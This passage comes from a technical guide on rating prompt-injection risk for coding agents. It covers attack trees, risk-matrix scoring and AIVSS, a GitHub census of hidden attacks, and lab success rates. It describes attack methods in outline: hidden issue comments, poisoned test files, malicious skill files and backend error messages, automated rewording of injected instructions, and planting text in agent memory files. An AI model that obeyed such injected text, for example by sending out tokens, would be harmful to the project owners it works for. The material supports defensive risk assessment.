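Accidents have no attacker, so the analyst replaces capability fit with the inherent probability that the event happens. Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance of a faulty command as Moderate and have no control that reduces it. They treat this inherent probability as an upper limit, so the result stays Moderate even though residual success is High. The combination table would have made it High. Their rule is more sensible, because a mistake can't do damage more often than the agent makes it. But the published fall in risk from 6 to 3 depends on it. Under the combination table, the risk would fall from 9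 to 6.

The impact grade for the accident is also debatable. The study's impact table rates accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High. MATRA gives a scenario the highest impact found for any threat source, so the accident gets the attack's grade. With its own grade, the accident would start at Moderate (4) and fall to Low (2). A team that compares accidents with attacks should grade their impacts separately, or accidents will be rated as more severe than the business considers them.

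### What the highest and lowest grades hide

MATRA's rule for combining leaves is easy to apply, but it ignores how many leaves there are. Suppose an attacker has five independent routes to a goal, and each works 20% of the time. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%.

Taking the highest grade gives the likelihood of a single route, 20%. On NIST's scale, that is the difference between Low and Moderate.

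The rule also overrates attacks that require many steps. If an attack needs three independent steps and each works half the time, the chance that all three work is 0.5³ = 12.5%, but taking the lowest grade gives 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule underrates goals with many routes, and recommend looking at the full attack surface as well as the easiest path. They leave a formal way of combining uncertain likelihoods to future work.

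In the running example, the two errors partly cancel. If each leaf worked half the time, independently of the others, the attacker would steer the agent 87.5% of the time, read the token 50% of the time and send it out 87.5% of the time. The chance of all three would be about 38%, below the 50% that the highest-and-lowest rule would give.

These calculations assume that routes succeed or fail independently, which is rarely realistic for a coding agent. L1 and L2 both rely on the same model following a stranger's text. If it ignores the text in an issue, it will probably ignore the same text in a pull request. If five routes each have a 20% chance of success and always succeed or fail together, the combined chance is still 20%, but if no two ever succeed on the same occasion, it is 100%.

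Dependence between steps usually helps the attacker. A model that has accepted the fake maintenance mode in issue 28575 would probably carry out the rest of the instructions too. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have worked:

P(steer, read and send) = P(steer) × P(read | steer) × P(send | steer and read).

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 90% and 90% gives about 40%, more than three times the 12.5% for three independent steps at 50% each. If the three steps always succeeded or failed together, the result would be 50%, the same as under the lowest-grade rule. The rule is therefore more accurate for an attack in which one successful injection decides whether all the steps succeed than for one in which each step meets a separate obstacle.

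Attackers can also repeat an attempt. Anyone can open ten issues in a public repository, and if each has an independent 12.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 74%. That chance is lower if the model tends to reject the same trick every time.

Probabilities can also go wrong when a team moves between the tree and the list of attacks. With every leaf at 50%, each of the nine attacks in the running example has a 12.5% chance of succeeding. Treating them as independent would give a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, but the correct figure is 38% because all nine share L4 and several share other leaves. MATRA's rule always gives the same rating for the tree and the list, because taking the lowest grade distributes over taking the highest, which is the condition that Mauw and Oostdijk set.

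Risks from different trees can also depend on each other. NIST advises giving higher priority to a risk that is likely to set off others. For example, a stolen repository token could let an attacker tamper with the build and then with the product. The rating for the theft reflects this only if the team includes the later damage in the impact grade.

### OpenClaw's own risk matrix

A risk matrix can also leave threats out. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, lists 22 threats but rates only 13 in its matrix, although the introduction describes the matrix as covering all of them. The other nine include everything under reconnaissance and discovery, the tactics by which an attacker learns about a system. A reader can't tell from the matrix whether the maintainers consider these nine threats minor or haven't rated them yet. One of them, T-PERSIST-003, has a recommended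 fix with a priority despite being missing from the matrix.

Some of the 13 ratings conflict with each other:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-EXFIL-003: harvesting credentials | Medium | Critical | Critical | P0 |
| T-IMPACT-001: executing commands | Medium | Critical | High | P1 |
| T-IMPACT-002: exhausting resources | High | Medium | High | P1 |
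| T-EVADE-001: evading marketplace moderation | High | Medium | Medium | P2 |

Threats with the same likelihood and impact sometimes get different risk ratings. Medium likelihood and Critical impact give a Critical risk in one row and a High risk in another. High likelihood and Medium impact also give a High risk in some cases and a Medium risk in others. The difference affects the order of work, since a recommended fix for the credential threat is listed for immediate action and the command threat is left for the next round.

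OpenClaw's contributor guide explains part of this. It defines a Critical risk as either "full system compromise" or a high likelihood with a critical impact, and a High risk as either likely significant damage or a medium likelihood with a critical impact. A maintainer can therefore rate a threat Critical for full system compromise, regardless of its likelihood. But an attacker who can execute commands seems at least as close to full compromise as one who harvests credentials, so this exception would better fit command execution, which is rated lower.

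The maintainers may have had good reasons for each rating. If so, they should record those reasons beside the matrix, because another reviewer who follows the grades will get different ratings.

The matrix also gives different priorities to steps of the same attack. In one of OpenClaw's example attacks, someone publishes a malicious skill, gets it past the marketplace's moderation and then harvests credentials. Publishing the skill and harvesting credentials both have the top priority, P0. Evading moderation is P2, although the attack fails without it, because it does no damage by itself and its impact is therefore rated only Medium. MATRA avoids this by rating impact at the root of the attack tree, which all the steps share.

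### Objections to risk matrices

Even a consistent matrix has mathematical limits. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. The other pairs either get the same rating or may be ranked in the wrong order.

To see both problems, suppose a team uses MATRA's last table with NIST's range of 21 to 79% for a Moderate likelihood and sets the boundary between Moderate and High impact at a loss of $1 million.

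| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | $1.2 million | $300,000 | High (6) |
| B | 75% | $0.9 million | $675,000 | Moderate (4) |
| C | 75% | $40 million | $30 million | High (6) |

A and C have the same rating, although C's expected loss is 100 times A's. Cox calls this range compression. The matrix also ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is more than twice A's.

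Such reversals are more common when likelier risks tend to be less serious. If every pair of risks on a team's list were like A and B, the matrix would rank every pair wrongly, while tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly. Cox describes matrices in such cases as "worse than useless". According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this inverse relationship between likelihood and severity is quite common, because many situations combine frequent minor problems with rare severe ones. It probably holds for coding agents too, since an agent may weaken a test fairly often with little harm, while the theft of a signing key should be rare and very damaging.

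Cox also objects that the categories are a poor guide to spending. In the OpenClaw case, for example, the container closes one of the routes by which customer data can leave, but the rating stays at 9. A manager who went by the rating alone would see no benefit from the container, and then a large benefit from whichever control closed the last route. That view is roughly right for a determined attacker, but the container already helps against accidents, which may take any route.

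Cox's remaining objection is that users have to interpret the matrix's input categories subjectively and may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. In MATRA, this applies most clearly to the skill grades, because a one-step difference can make the risk 6 instead of 3.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on Cox's work and calls for replacing the grades with estimated ranges for probability and loss, and carrying the uncertainty through the whole calculation. For example, a team might put the chance of losing the token this year at 5 to 40%, and the cost at $50,000 to $2 million. Numeric ranges expose disagreements that two people might miss if they both chose "Moderate" but meant different things by it.

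### Why teams still use coarse grades

Defenders of risk matrices usually argue that they are practical. Julian Talbot (2018) finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting complicated risks concisely, but concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Van hamme and colleagues deliberately use coarse scales because their ratings rest on expert judgement, and having only three grades limits how much false precision an expert can claim. Each leaf of the attack tree has its own recorded grade, so a reviewer can also see where a disagreement starts.

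Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements inside them. The argument is mainly mathematical, and Cox notes that little research has tested whether matrices improve decisions. That lack of research is a reason to doubt matrices, but it doesn't show that the same experts would do better with percentages. If a percentage range is only a guess, decimals can make it look like a measurement.

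Matrices are most reliable when they compare extremes. A risk in MATRA's Very High cell has a greater likelihood and impact than any risk in the Very Low cell, so the order is right whatever the exact numbers are. Matrices are less reliable in the middle of the table, where they compare likely but modest losses with unlikely but severe ones. NIST adds that a risk near the border between two grades has to go into one of them, which can change its priority considerably.

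Three grades are enough for the running example, because nothing blocks the attacker at any step, the damage would be serious, and more exact numbers wouldn't change the decision to act. More exact numbers would matter if the team could implement only one of two controls for two different risks, both rated 6. The team should then at least write down the probability range and time period each grade represents, and check whether its preferred order holds at both ends of the ranges.

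### DREAD, CVSS and AIVSS

Some scoring systems add more factors to avoid coarse grades. DREAD, which Microsoft engineers developed in the early 2000s, scores a threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, often from 0 to 10, and takes the average. This average mixes likelihood with impact, which can mislead. A flaw that does no damage and affects nobody, but is easy to reproduce, exploit and discover, scores (0 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 6. Multiplying likelihood by impact would give zero. Microsoft later stopped using DREAD, partly because different people gave the same threat very different scores.

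In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) keep likelihood and impact separate but grade each from 1 to 5. They apply attack trees to a medical system and, like Van hamme and colleagues, take the likelihood from the most feasible path. They give an attack that causes a wrong diagnosis through prompt injection a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a risk of 20. The finer grades separate more risks, but the likelihood grade still mixes ease with frequency. Its top level covers both trivial exploits and exploits that people have seen in the field. The hidden comment in the running example would qualify on both counts.

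The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to score software flaws. It scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches it, what access and user help the attack needs, and how it harms the affected system. Version 4.0 separately grades harm to other systems, which is useful for agents because a compromise can easily spread through their tools. But the base score measures a flaw's severity, not the likelihood of an attack. CVSS also applies only to specific flaws, so it suits Plugin4Shell, where one line of code was missing, but not the running example, which contains no such bug.

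OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, contact with other agents, and self-modification. OWASP then calculates

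uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP rates demonstrations almost as high as real attacks because many exploits for agents are plain text that anyone can reuse. In an investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) similarly uses the maturity of an attack as a stand-in for its likelihood.

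In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a customer-service agent a message that causes errors in the agents behind it. The CVSS score is 7.1 and the factors add up to 8, so the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 2.25. Without mitigations, the final score is 9.4, which moves the flaw from High to Critical.

The formula has some odd consequences. All ten factors count equally, so poor logs add as much to the score as broad access to production systems. The uplift is also small when the CVSS score is already high. Another of OWASP's examples rises from 9.4 to 9.9, so removing all the agent's risky properties would lower it by only half a point unless the assessor also recalculated the CVSS score. OWASP also describes a flaw that rises from 2.1 to 7.1, and rightly concludes that the team should restrict the agent in such a case because fixing the flaw alone would change little.

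Mitigations can lower an AIVSS score by at most a third, because the smallest mitigation factor is 0.67. OWASP justifies this limit by saying that agents are unpredictable, and calls the value provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work. The limit resembles the floor in MATRA's tables and causes the same problem when a control removes a step entirely. A flaw that scores 10.0 without mitigations can't fall below 6.7, even if the agent no longer holds the credential the attacker wanted.

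OWASP warns that the scores rank risks but don't measure how far apart they are. It tells assessors not to average the scores, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. For setting priorities, the scores therefore reduce to four grades: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

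## What evidence can a likelihood rating rest on?

A likelihood rating depends on how often anyone attempts the attack, how often the agent reads what the attacker wrote, and how often the attack then succeeds. MATRA's ratings leave out the first of these. To combine all three, a team can calculate the expected number of successful attacks in a year as

*n* × *a* × *r* × *s*,

where *n* is the number of issues, pull requests and comments the project receives in a year, *a* is the share of them that carry an attack, *r* is the chance that the agent reads such an item, and *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds once the agent has read it. The product *n* × *a* is the base rate. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady pace, the probability of at least one success in the year is 1 − e^(−*nars*).

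Researchers have measured *s* many times, because they can do so in a laboratory. Evidence about *a* is much scarcer.

### How often anyone tries

The best evidence on attempts comes from the GitHub search in which Nakibly and Babo found issue 28575. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They added about 48 million older items and comments from GH Archive, a public log that captures only part of GitHub's activity. Among these 142.7 million items they found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or one in 3.3 million.

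The researchers found the 43 attacks among about 4.9 million items containing text that GitHub hides from human readers. Two language models narrowed these down to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 7,890 of those, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. The researchers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand. The models had labelled 1,019 of them as attacks, but only 32 were, and the researchers found another 11 attacks under a different label. A team that estimated its base rate from a scanner's raw alerts could easily be wrong by a factor of 20.

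Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a particular agent that the project's maintainers run. Of these, 17 targeted agents that sort issues, five targeted agents in build pipelines, and two targeted agents that review code. Nine attacks, including issue 28575, named the agent's real tools or output fields. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour for proving that an attack worked, so some of the attackers may have been researchers. Nakibly and Babo count these as attacks because the same services can receive real secrets.

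The attacks were also unevenly spread between the leaves of the running example, with 39 in issues (L1) and only four in pull requests (L2). MATRA gave both leaves the same grade, but attackers on GitHub preferred issues.

The census covers only hidden text and leaves out instructions in visible titles or descriptions, in commit messages, in source code, and in rule files such as AGENTS.md. Ordinary pull request titles worked in earlier demonstrations, so an attacker doesn't need to hide the text if nobody reads it before the agent does. The models may also have missed some attacks. One in 3.3 million is therefore a minimum for issues, pull requests and comments, and it doesn't cover false error reports or MCP tool descriptions.

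Liu and colleagues tested 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 (cited in Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*). Someone who installed 20 of these skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. But people don't choose skills at random, and popular skills could be safer than average or more attractive to hijackers.

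### An estimate for one project

Suppose the repository in the running example receives 10,000 issues, pull requests and comments a month, or 120,000 a year. At GitHub's average rate, it should expect

120,000 × 43 / 142,700,000 ≈ 0.036

hidden attacks a year, or one every 28 years. On the frequency scale that NIST uses for accidents, that would be Very Low.

But attackers choose their targets, and 19 of the 43 attacks were on repositories of six companies: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic.

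| Repository | Attacks found |
|---|---|
| google-gemini/gemini-cli | 4 |
| microsoft/agent-framework | 3 |
| Azure/azure-sdk-for-js | 3 |
| openai/codex | 2 |
| elastic/ecs | 2 |
| Five other repositories of these companies | 1 each |

One account made another 11 attacks. On one day in June, it filed the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that picked up the work to star and follow the account first. That leaves 13 attacks across the rest of GitHub, or about one in 11 million items. At that rate, the example project would receive about one attack every 90 years.

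The gemini-cli repository was attacked far more often than GitHub's average rate predicts. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence. The first attack on gemini-cli was number 21573, in March, and the fourth and last was number 28901, in August, so three attacks followed the first within about 7,300 items. The average rate predicts 0.002 attacks in that many items, and the actual number was more than a thousand times higher. Choosing the most frequently attacked project exaggerates the difference, but that alone can't explain one this large.

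The average of one in 3.3 million fits neither gemini-cli nor an obscure project well. A team should consider which of the two its project more closely resembles, based on whether a stranger's issue can start the agent, whether a public workflow file shows the agent's name and tools, and how many people would install a tampered release. Most of the 142.7 million items were presumably in projects without an agent that strangers can trigger, so adding one probably raises a project's base rate. The most useful figure would be the number of attacks per project with a publicly triggered agent, but nobody has published it.

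The census doesn't show whether attacks are becoming more common. The four months with complete data had 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks, and the first of these months includes the 11 bait issues.

### Whether the agent reads the text

For a triage agent that starts on every new issue, *r* is close to 1 unless the workflow strips hidden comments first. For a developer's own agent, *r* depends on what the developer asks for and how long the text stays online. When Nakibly and Babo checked in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still in place, some in issues that the maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an attack that no agent read in July can still reach an agent that searches old bug reports in December.

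In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent read a planted command separately from whether the attack succeeded. They put a data-stealing command in 20 real repositories, either directly in a setup or test file or in a script that the file calls. They then asked the agent to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature, and varied the wording of the request and the agent's skills and rules. Their main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, and an attack counted as successful if a mock server received the stolen data.

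| Without extra skills or rules | Setting up the project | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex read the poisoned file | 86.4% | 72.3% |
| Attack succeeded after Codex had read the file | 26.4% | 51.3% |
| Attack succeeded overall | 29.6% | 44.7% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 22.8% for setup and 37.1% for tests, both below the overall success rates. The remaining successes must come from runs in which Codex never opened the file. A build tool or test runner executes the code in these files whether or not Codex has read them. In setup runs where Codex hadn't read the file, the attack succeeded about half the time, almost twice as often as when it had. Reading the file probably gave Codex a chance to notice the command.

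For poisoned code, then, *r* has to cover every way the code could run. The simpler definition is enough for the hidden comments in the running example, because the model can't follow a comment it hasn't read.

Most other laboratory tests make sure that the agent reads the attacker's text, so their success rates assume that *r* is close to 1.

### Replaying the 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether each attack from GitHub could work on five models. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack targeted, with simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out eight (19%), one of them only in part.

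Luna followed four of the eight attacks meant to forge an agent's verdict, four of the 19 meant to steal secrets, and none of the 16 meant to use the agent for a side job. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against triage agents. A team that runs an agent on every new issue has a good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so the agents that strangers can most easily reach may run on the models least able to resist attacks.

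The other models had no failures, but a model that resists all 43 attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Each model also gave only one response, so the researchers judged longer attacks by their first step. Sometimes a model resisted the attack but also failed to do the work. Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and for six of those it still returned none after the researchers removed the hidden text.

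These rates cover the whole attack, because the researchers counted a success only when the model performed the action the attacker wanted. A team that uses 19% for the running example should not multiply it by separate probabilities that the agent reads the token and sends it out.

### Why success rates differ so much

In tests where researchers write the attacks themselves, success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%, partly because the tests measure quite different situations.

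How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the attacker's position in the workflow. *CARI* (Fu, Wu et al., 2026) studies an attacker who controls a service that the developer's program depends on, such as a backend run by another team. While trying to repair a failing test, the agent contacts the service and receives an error message with malicious instructions worded as recovery advice. The study tested ten attacks on five models in four programming languages, with 15 trials of each combination, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%).

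The researchers then put exactly the same text in three different places:

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| The service's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The task told the agent to look at the text in all three cases, so differences in whether it read the text can't explain these results. Plausibly, the agent treats advice in the service's reply as part of the job because it needs the reply to fix the fault. A team should therefore be cautious about using a rate for hidden comments in issues to estimate the risk from error messages.

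Success rates also depend on the harness. Those 3,000 trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. When Fu and colleagues repeated the Python version in commercial products, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues also found that 22.6% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in Codex, but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

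Part of that last gap may reflect how much each agent got done. In the same results, Codex completed 36.8% of its tasks and OpenCode 20.6%, and an agent that stops before running the tests won't run a poisoned one. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had an even lower attack success rate, 6.6%, but the paper records it as completing none of its tasks, which suggests a problem with the runs or the scoring. The completion figures are unreliable in general, since another table in the paper gives 64.3% for the same Codex runs.

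The task can affect the attack's success rate as much as the harness does. Across all the wordings and rules that Zhu and colleagues tried with Codex and GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature, and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Codex warned the user in about a third of setup runs but in fewer than a tenth of test runs. The researchers think the agent inspects a configuration file when setting up a project but treats test files as something to run.

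The user's wording had a smaller effect. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with neutral requests, 26.5% with requests full of typos and 20.5% with very terse ones. Only the drop for terse requests was statistically significant. In one repository, the terse request led the agent to run two test commands instead of six and stop before it reached the poisoned test. Terse requests seem to work by making the agent do less, so they are not much of a safety measure.

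### How hard the attacker tries

A fixed set of attacks can make an agent look safer than it would be against someone who keeps improving the text. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tested instructions that make an agent replace a well-known Python package with the attacker's own copy. They compared several ways of writing these instructions on five open-weight models:

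| How the attacker wrote the instruction | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| By hand, combining known tricks | 15.0% |
| With TAP, an existing automated search | about 45% |
| With PackHallu, the researchers' own search | 79.3% |

Over 20 rounds, PackHallu has a language model work out why an instruction failed, rewrite it, and test the new versions on a stand-in agent. The success rates count code that imports the attacker's package. PackHallu's rate was 67.7% when the code also had to run successfully. The attacker had an advantage in this comparison because the stand-in agent used the same model and harness as the victim.

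Even simple rewording can get an agent to carry out an attack it would otherwise not. In the study by Fu and colleagues, Codex and Claude Code never followed the original instructions to loosen file permissions or add an attacker's SSH key. When the researchers replaced the explicit commands with vaguer diagnostic language, between 33% and 47% of the attacks succeeded. The original 0% success rate applied only to one wording, so a team that used it as the likelihood of the action itself would have badly underrated the risk.

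Most of the attacks on GitHub seem to have come from people who put in much less effort than this. The 19% from the replay is therefore a reasonable starting point for a casual attacker, but too low for one who has practised on the same model.

### What counts as a success

The highest attack success rates for commercial products come from the malicious skill files that Yang and colleagues tested. They had six language models describe each of 471 real attack commands as a routine step that the agent must complete before starting work, which produced 2,826 skill files. The attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% with Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. Agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2% of all runs.

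Several features of this test push the rates up. The harness approved every action automatically, and the request included an instruction to review the available skills before starting. A run also counted as a success if the agent announced that it would execute the command, even if the command then failed. Three language models judged the transcripts by majority vote, and for Qwen Code they agreed no more often than chance would predict. A rate based on any one judge could have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points. The final labels agreed well with a sample that people had labelled, so the overall result is more reliable than the individual judges.

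The selection of test cases can also inflate a rate. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates attacks on the files that agents reload in every session, such as AGENTS.md and their long-term memory. Some cases test whether an attacker can plant an instruction in these files, and others test whether an instruction already there leads to harm. The researchers kept a case in the 330-case benchmark only if the attack had already worked on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 generated samples, about 20% of the planting attacks and 46% of the others had passed this filter.

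The selected attacks succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 in 65% of cases, both for planting and for the harmful follow-up. Against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded in 26.7% of planting cases and 21.7% of follow-up cases. Attacks not selected this way would presumably succeed less often. An attack that works once in a demonstration also won't necessarily work again. Every selected case had worked once on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but when repeated there, 81.3% of planting cases and 90.7% of follow-up cases succeeded.

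A complete attack also needs both stages to succeed. If the stages were independent, the chance of planting an instruction and the agent then carrying it out would be 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 42% for Codex and about 6% for Claude Code. The actual figures would be higher if success at the first stage makes success at the second more likely.

### From a success rate to a yearly probability

A success rate applies to a single attempt, and the probability for a year also depends on how many attempts there are. The following estimates use the census and the replay, and assume that the agent reads every item:

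| Project and model | Attacks a year | Success rate | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average project with 10,000 items a month, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.036 | 19% | 0.7% |
| Project attacked as often as gemini-cli, GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 | 19% | 81% |
| Project attacked as often as gemini-cli, a model that resisted all 43 attacks | 9 | 0–7% | 0–47% |

The rate of nine attacks a year is extrapolated from the three that Nakibly and Babo found in gemini-cli during the four months with complete data. It is rough, especially because two of the three appeared on the same day and may have had the same author. Attempts by one person aren't independent, because the attacker can learn from a failure and change the text.

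The success rate is the same in the first two rows, but the yearly probability is more than 100 times higher in the second. The malicious backend in the *CARI* study had a 94.8% success rate, but the attacker first has to take control of a service that the developer's program uses. Nobody has counted how often that happens, so the success rate can't be turned into a yearly probability.

For the running example, the team could record a chance of about 1% a year if the project is obscure, and a very high chance if it is as prominent as gemini-cli. That range is too wide for a single grade, so the team next needs to find out whether anyone has a reason to attack the project. This matters much more than the team's choice of model.

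### Results for newer models

Many of these measurements are of models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the tests included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The most recent models tested were the five in the replay of the GitHub attacks.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. When Zhu and colleagues switched Codex from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the attack success rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 23.0%.

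Good results on an established benchmark can be misleading too. According to Li and colleagues, attacks succeed at most 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two earlier prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. When the same two models ran in OpenClaw on the new planting cases, attacks succeeded 64.7% and 62.0% of the time. The new cases were selected from ones that had already worked, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

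For a current model, a team should check the system card, which is the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Prompt injection rates measured in a web browser or chat window are a poor substitute for rates measured in a coding agent. The team should also note how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt the text to the model, and whether the developer's own filters were switched on. If the success rate is 1% for one attempt with a fixed text, it could be much higher for an attacker who can retry and adapt the text.

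### Asking experts, or language models

When nobody has counted attacks, a team has to rely on judgement. The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, makes expert judgement more systematic. Each expert gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A coding agent's model and harness can change several times before such a study ends.

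The researchers therefore replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models. Five copies of a model each play a different kind of expert, and another instance summarises their arguments between rounds. To test the panel's accuracy, the researchers took published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one rate at a time, showed the panel the others, and asked for an estimate in a single round. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panel, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents' success rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

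The panels used more than the pattern in the numbers. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks.

These results support using such a panel for *s*, at least when it can see measurements of similar systems. They provide little evidence about the base rate, because none of the benchmarks records how often real attackers try anything. Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human experts in three earlier studies. The estimates agreed on most quantities, but differed most for distant forecasts and for open-ended counts, a category that includes the number of attacks a project will receive next year.

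The panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A team that asks a language model for a range should assume that the range is too narrow.

Human experts may not estimate base rates much better than a language model does, since both have the same scarce data. If a human panel and a model agree, that may only mean that their ratings draw on the same threat reports.

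The wording of the question can matter as much as whom the team asks. In a study of ransomware, language models' estimates differed systematically from those of human experts. Their written reasons showed that the question didn't make clear what to assume, and the estimates became consistent after the researchers clarified it. "How likely is prompt injection?" is unclear in the same way, because one person may estimate the chance that someone attempts an attack and another the chance that it works.

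A team could instead ask how many hidden attacks its repository will receive in the next 12 months, and give the census average as a starting point. Anyone whose estimate is far from that average should explain what makes the project different. The team should ask separately how often the agent would send out the token after reading such an attack. It can measure this by running the test with a worthless token, so it doesn't have to rely on opinion.

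## How is each control matched to the threats it answers?

After rating its attack trees, a team has to choose controls and record which leaf each one answers and what risk remains. This record is the mitigation mapping. A mapping can list a mitigation for every threat and still leave some attack routes open, as in the May 2026 threat model of Apache Magpie's security skills. The mitigation listed for a flood of bogus reports, M.10, is the mailing list's own moderation, which Magpie doesn't control. Another threat is an email that tells the agent to act as a different skill and apply a patch. One of its two mitigations, M.7, is a convention for writing skills that no software enforces. The maintainers admit both weaknesses, but a reader who only checked that each threat had a mitigation number would miss them.

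### What a mapping entry records

A useful entry names the leaf, the control, whether it prevents, limits or detects the step, the evidence that it is in place, and the remaining risk. For the running example, the team might write:

| Target | Control | Function | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Hidden comment in an issue | Strip HTML comments before the agent reads the issue | Prevents | Hidden text from a test issue is missing from the agent's context | Instructions in visible text |
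| L3 Malicious plugin | Compare the installed commit with the reviewed one | Prevents | Installation stops after a tester alters the plugin | A plugin that was already malicious at review |
| L4 Read the token | Keep the token in a separate process that posts labels and comments for the agent | Prevents | A search of the agent's environment and files finds no test token | Copies that the search missed |
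| L5 Public comment | Reject comments that contain the token | Prevents | A comment with a worthless test token never appears | An encoded or split token |
| L6 Network request | Allow only listed hosts | Prevents | A request to an unlisted host fails | Data sent through a listed host |
| L7 Workflow log | Raise an alarm when the token appears in a log | Detects | A test entry sets off the alarm | Someone copies the token before the team revokes it |
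| Root | Let the token change labels and comments but not code | Limits | An attempt to push code with the token fails | False labels and comments |

The evidence for each control should be a test that another person can repeat. For example, a failed request to an unlisted host shows that an allow-list works for at least that request, while the statement "We use an allow-list" only describes an intention.

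Writing down the remaining risk can also reveal an attack missing from the tree. Stripping HTML comments answers L1 as drawn, but an attacker could put the same instructions in the visible text of the issue, and the tree has no leaf for that. The team should widen L1 to cover all text in an issue, and the control would then answer only part of L1.

The remaining risk for L6 exists in Magpie too, where a compromised package could send a stolen token to GitHub itself. The maintainers therefore also restrict what the token can do, but accept that a thief could still write to one repository.

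With the control on the root, unlike the others, every step of the attack could still succeed, but the outsider would get a token that can't change the project's code. If the team then lowers the impact rating from High to Moderate, the risk score falls from 9 to 6, with likelihood unchanged.

### Cut sets

In the running example, a team could block more than half of the leaves (L1, L2, L5 and L6) and still lose the token. The outsider would use a malicious plugin (L3), read the token (L4) and leave it in the workflow log (L7).

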